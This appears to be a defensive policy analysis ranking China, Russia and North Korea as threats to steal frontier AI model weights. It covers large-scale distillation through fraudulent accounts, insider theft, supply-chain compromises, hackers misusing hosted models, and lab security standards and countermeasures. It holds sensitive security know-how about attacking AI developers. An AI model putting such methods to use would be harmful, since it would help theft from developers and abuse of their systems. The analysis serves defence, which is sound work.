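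Buying the weights from North Korea could also let China deny that it had stolen from an American company. This benefit seems modest, because the US would be about as angry to find a stolen American model in a Chinese data centre, however China got it. The purchase would also give North Korea leverage over China, and North Korea could sell the same weights to Russia. If China wants deniability, it can hire its own criminals or contractors, over whom it has much more control.

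#### What China's tolerance shows

China lets North Korea earn money on its territory. In its study of overseas labour, MSMT estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Koreans work there. About 10,000 arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, after 10,000 to 20,000 temporarily returned in the preceding years. This many people can't cross a guarded border without the authorities knowing, so China almost certainly allows them in as a matter of policy.

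North Korea's launderers rely on China too. MSMT's October 2025 report found that they had used at least 15 Chinese banks. MSMT's member governments have given Beijing names, photographs, passport details and bank account numbers for traders who turned stolen cryptocurrency into cash. China gave no sign of having acted on the information. Two of the traders, employees of a company in Shenzhen, also helped North Korean hackers plan thefts.

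A buyer in China could pay North Korea for a model by putting yuan into accounts that North Koreans already control under Chinese names, and the money might never pass through an American bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. The same brokers could also introduce the hackers to a buyer.

China's tolerance of North Korean workers and money launderers doesn't show that Beijing receives what North Korea steals. China can tolerate them by doing nothing, and it may prefer that to having a bankrupt neighbour. Buying a stolen model would take a decision by someone senior and bring China into direct confrontation with Washington. The hackers also don't treat Chinese companies as off limits. MSMT reports that they targeted an employee of the Chinese investment company Fenbushi Capital with fake meeting links in December 2024.

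A private Chinese company might be a more likely buyer than the state. An AI company falling behind its rivals could judge the deal on commercial grounds and might pay through a broker without asking who the thieves were. It could run the stolen model privately, train its own model on the output and delete the stolen copy. The American developer's secret phrase would probably no longer work on the new model, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had used stolen weights or distilled the American model through ordinary accounts.

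## How AI developers should rank North Korea against China and Russia

The order in which an AI company should prepare for attacks from China, Russia and North Korea depends on what it is deciding. China is the most likely to try to steal a leading model's weights and could do the most with them. Russia has excellent hackers but has shown less interest in American models. North Korea is the most likely to have someone among the company's job applicants today.

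### China's record

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, which Beijing tacitly encourages but doesn't direct. So their advisory is mainly evidence about Chinese companies, and only indirectly about the Chinese state.

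Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In February, according to Lawfare, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges for all the Chinese labs it had caught by then. Anthropic competes with these labs and the figures are its own, but the three agencies reached a similar conclusion.

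Distillation is different from stealing weights. The Chinese companies sent Claude questions and kept the answers, but its weights stayed on the servers, so the companies still had to train their own models. Limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't have stopped them. If the average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens of about four bytes each, Alibaba collected about 1.2 terabytes of text, more than half the size of the illustrative 2-terabyte model. The campaigns are strong evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but they show very little about whether Chinese hackers could copy the weights.

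Distillation may make theft less tempting, since it lets a company copy some of a model's abilities at little risk. But it only works on models the company can query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China has most reason to steal unreleased models, especially those that speed up AI research. Better defences against distillation could strengthen that motive. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese companies will need another way to keep up.

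An employee carried out the best-documented theft from an AI developer for China's benefit. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. He pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that the government had ordered it. Ding took know-how rather than weights, so his case is better evidence about insiders than about the security of a 2-terabyte weights file.

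Chinese state hackers have also broken into Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies, as The Cipher Brief recounts. The same passage mentions the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages, but that one probably shouldn't be attributed to China, because OpenAI's executives reportedly believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

### Russia's record

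In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading some of its senior executives' email since the previous November. The US and British governments attribute this group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, then used the account's permissions to reach the mailboxes. Microsoft thought they were initially looking for what the company knew about them. In March it added that they had used stolen information to access some of its source code and internal systems, and had increased their password guessing as much as tenfold in February.

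Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, so the intrusion put Russian spies inside a company that serves frontier AI. The intrusion is good evidence that they are skilled and persistent, but weak evidence that they are interested in AI, because nothing Microsoft published suggests they looked for model weights.

Russian spies' more recent thefts resemble North Korea's. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group, which it connects to Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It seemed particularly interested in drone control and AI vision software. For a large language model, the group relied on hosted access.

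### The three states on the same measures

The confidence level in each cell is for the judgement, which may be uncertain even where the facts behind it are solid.

| Measure | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to steal weights | Strong. Its companies already copy American models and would gain most from an unreleased one. Confidence: medium. | Moderate. It has no frontier model, but its developers get by with free Chinese ones. Confidence: low. | Weak to moderate. Its spies like to run models privately, but its best thieves earn more from cryptocurrency. Confidence: low. |
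| Capability | Highest. It has by far the most hackers and has breached Microsoft and telephone networks. Confidence: high. | Very high. The SVR reached Microsoft's executives and source code. Confidence: high. | High at deceiving staff and remote intrusion, weak at physical operations in the United States. Confidence: medium. |
| Ability to use the weights | Full. It can run the model, train it further and learn from it. Confidence: high. | Partial. It can run one model but is short of chips for more training. Confidence: medium. | Limited. It would need a few smuggled or rented servers and couldn't build a successor. Confidence: medium. |
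| Likelihood of passing them on | Low for the file itself, which would lose its value as a secret. A company might distil it and publish the result. Confidence: medium. | Low. It has few partners that could pay, and no public record of such trades. Confidence: low. | Highest of the three. It has sold missiles and offered stolen data to a gang, though buyers for weights are scarce. Confidence: medium. |
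| Tolerance of being caught | Moderate. It has trade with the United States to lose, but exposure hasn't stopped its hacking. Confidence: medium. | High. The SVR attacked Microsoft harder after the disclosure. Confidence: medium. | Very high. It went on robbing cryptocurrency companies after the FBI had blamed it for Bybit. Confidence: high. |
| Record against AI developers | Longest. Mass distillation by companies and one convicted insider, but no public theft of frontier weights. Confidence: high. | One deep intrusion at a company that hosts models, apparently for other purposes. Confidence: medium. | Job applications and misuse of hosted models, with no known theft of AI research or weights. Confidence: medium. |

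Adding up these cells as scores would be a mistake, because a very low rating on one measure can cancel high ratings on the others. A state must want the weights, get them and be able to use them for the theft to do much damage. North Korea's indifference to being caught, for example, matters only if it has some reason to steal the weights.

### Three different orders

China ranks first for attempts aimed at the weights themselves, because it has the strongest motive and the resources to keep trying. I would put Russia second because it could mount a better operation than North Korea, but the order of these two is close to a guess, since there is no public record of either looking for weights. One reason to rank North Korea higher is that its hackers break into many companies and then search for anything useful.

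Which state could do the most harm with a stolen model depends on the kind of harm. China ranks first if the concern is a rival catching up with or overtaking American AI, because neither North Korea nor Russia could use a stolen research model to build the next one. For theft from companies and individuals, North Korea has the clearest plan for turning any advantage into money.

Biological weapons are harder to judge. The US State Department has assessed that both Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. Russia inherited knowledge from a very large Soviet program, so a model's advice might help it less than it would help North Korea. But a government that can make a weapon may never use it, and stolen weights aren't the only source of help. In one 30-day check, Anthropic found about 35 research projects on its platform linked to institutions of adversarial states,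 though most were ordinary civilian science.

North Korea is by far the biggest threat to a company's hiring pipeline today. Its IT workers apply for so many jobs that an AI company can receive their applications without being a target. China probably ranks above North Korea as a threat from people who already have sensitive access. Ding was a real engineer working under his own name, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong.

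North Korea and Russia are closer in attacks through software suppliers. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the network software company SolarWinds installed an update that Russia's SVR had altered. In 2023, the security company Mandiant found that North Korean hackers had altered 3CX's desktop phone program. The hackers got into 3CX after an employee installed trading software that they had already tampered with at another supplier. North Korean hackers later compromised Bybit's wallet supplier as well. This recent record is strong enough that a developer should plan for North Korea and Russia equally.

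### The AI 2027 forecast

In the best-known prediction of a weights theft, the thief is China. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works out the security side of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about a race between one American and one Chinese AI project. In the scenario, China steals the American leader's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month, and the company responds to the theft by raising its security to a level that would stop standard state operations.

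Some of the forecast can now be checked, though the date it gives for the theft hasn't arrived. Dean expected leading American companies to reach roughly RAND's level 3 during 2026, and the December 2026 reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national effort around the middle of 2026. That part seems to be wrong or late, since the September advisory describes six separate companies that Beijing encourages but doesn't direct.

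The forecast isn't much use for ranking the three states, because the scenario is built around two of them and China's role comes from its assumptions about who is racing. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The question covered any state, so the result supports worrying about state theft in general.

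Dean's estimate of spies has the same weakness, because it rests on a historical analogy rather than a count. He assumes that 0.5 percent of the leading company's employees with access to its secrets are compromised, rising to 1 percent in 2026. He took the rate from spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project.

### Whom developers undertake to stop

Anthropic's published commitments are the most specific about attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) doesn't require ASL-3, the security standard Anthropic then applied to Claude Opus 4, to protect against state programs that specifically target the company. The reason given is that further testing should confirm that a model at this level wouldn't meaningfully increase such a state's ability to do harm.

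That reasoning fits China and Russia better than North Korea, because a state with plenty of its own experts gains less from a model that helps beginners. The 2025 policy had a separate threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, and Anthropic expected to need stronger security once a model crossed it. North Korea is an obvious example of such a state. As models improve, Anthropic's original reason for the exclusion may stop holding for North Korea before it does for China or Russia.

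The exclusion of insiders matters even more for North Korea. In May 2025 Anthropic widened it from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). The policy defines a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A North Korean hired as a web developer would count as a basic insider because he lacks that access, and as a state-compromised one because he works for the North Korean state. The standard covers basic insiders and excludes state-compromised ones, but the company's ordinary controls would have to deal with him before anyone knew whether he was state-compromised.

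The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that help beginners make known biological or chemical weapons. Security around RAND's SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, for models that could help create new weapons or automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

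The company plans to go further. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic (2026) aims to make its systems much harder to steal from by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It has built prototypes of isolated working environments and intends to run some models in isolation soon. But it says it can't assure a particular level of protection against future attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the more ambitious projects are motivated by the possibility that the world's best-resourced attackers will one day target the company. That description fits China and Russia better than North Korea.

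OpenAI and Google have been less explicit about which attackers they are defending against. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed security controls for its more capable models but did not name the states those controls should stop. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons and SL4 for those that could automate AI research. By RAND's definitions, SL2 would not stop a serious operation by North Korea, China or Russia.

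### Whether defences against China stop everyone

For some defences, AI developers don't need to rank North Korea against China and Russia, because a company that could stop China's best hackers could presumably stop North Korea's too. For example, a strict limit on outgoing data slows the copying of a 2-terabyte file whoever is doing it, so a company about to install such a limit doesn't need to decide which state is the greatest threat.

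But no developer can yet stop China's best hackers. In Dean's scenario, even a top-priority government effort takes about a year to get from level 3 to level 5. A company can't do all of that work at once, so the order it chooses determines which attackers could still get in during that time.

The choice of a final level also depends on the attacker. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what safe AI development would require, argues that SL4 would withstand states' routine attacks but not their top-priority ones, and that this isn't enough for a model as valuable as the essay describes. This seems right for China, which could make stealing such a model a top priority and mount an OC5 operation to do it. North Korea's top-priority attacks would probably still be OC4, so SL4 might be enough against North Korea but not against China.

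The risk a state poses depends on the number of attacks it attempts as well as their quality, so two states in the same tier can pose very different risks. Dean counts a company as having reached a level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating a matching attack. At that threshold, a single attack would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of 14 independent attacks succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent.

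A plan drawn up only for China could also miss North Korean methods. Checks for foreign contacts and unexplained money might find an employee recruited by Chinese intelligence, but they would be much less useful against a North Korean using a real American's identity, because the American's record could be clean. Ranking threats by country could also lead a company to distrust its Chinese-born researchers, which would wrong many loyal people without helping the company detect a North Korean impostor.

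So tiers are better for deciding how strong the protection around the weights must eventually be, while ranking by actor is more useful for deciding what to fix this year and which attacks to rehearse.

### Defences that North Korea moves up the list

A company worried mainly about Chinese hackers might leave checking applicants' identities to its recruiters. One worried about North Korea would have its security team meet every new remote employee, either in person or through someone the team trusts, send the laptop only to a verified address, and watch for remote-control software on it. Contractors need the same checks, since their employers may hire less carefully.

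**Running outside code safely.** TraderTraitor's fake job tests succeed because engineers run a stranger's code on a machine they also use for work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a partial defence, which is to allow only approved programs to run on employees' devices. But a coding test may be a script that runs inside an approved program, such as Python. Engineers should open such code on a separate machine with no company logins, and they need a way to report a recruiter's approach without telling their manager that they were looking for another job.

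An Anthropic employee needs a physical security key, a stated reason and another person's approval to reach the weights, and the permission expires. Deceiving one engineer therefore isn't enough. However, Bybit also required several people to approve its transfers. The thieves altered what the wallet software displayed, so the approvers saw an ordinary transaction and signed a different one. An AI company should show the second person the request through a system that attackers can't alter by compromising the first person's laptop or supplier.

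Anthropic listed fake model weights among the traps it planned to set for intruders. Such decoys seem especially well suited to catching a group like Andariel, which catalogues whole drives and picks out what looks valuable. A careful SVR or Chinese team that had already read the engineers' messages would be more likely to know where the real weights were.

Some expensive measures would have lower priority if North Korea were the only concern. Sweeping offices for hidden microphones and shielding chips so that nobody can measure their power use mostly defend against states with more agents in the developer's country. A developer still needs these measures against China and Russia, but it shouldn't put off checking job applicants until it has paid for the measures.

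### What would change North Korea's rank

An AI agreement between the United States and China could raise North Korea's rank even if North Korea itself didn't change. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry match security for the most capable models to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. If China joined and kept to the rules, Russia and North Korea would be the main states left to plan for. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, so few people would expect it to sign an AI agreement and keep to it.

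The threat from North Korea also depends on the supply of free models. North Korea would have more to gain from theft if American companies stopped the distillation that helps Chinese labs produce these models, or if Beijing stopped its labs from publishing weights. Stopping distillation, a measure aimed at China, would therefore make North Korea a more serious threat.

Evidence that a North Korean spying unit had frontier-class servers would also raise the country's rank, because the lack of such servers is one of the main practical obstacles. Evidence that a foreign buyer had ordered a particular model in advance would raise it too. A purchase of servers alone would be ambiguous, because the same machines can run the best free models.

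North Korea's rank on the hiring measure could fall quite quickly. If AI companies met all their remote staff in person and required their contractors to do the same, most applicants using false identities would presumably move on to easier employers. Hackers who pose as recruiters would still be a threat, because they approach engineers the company has already checked.
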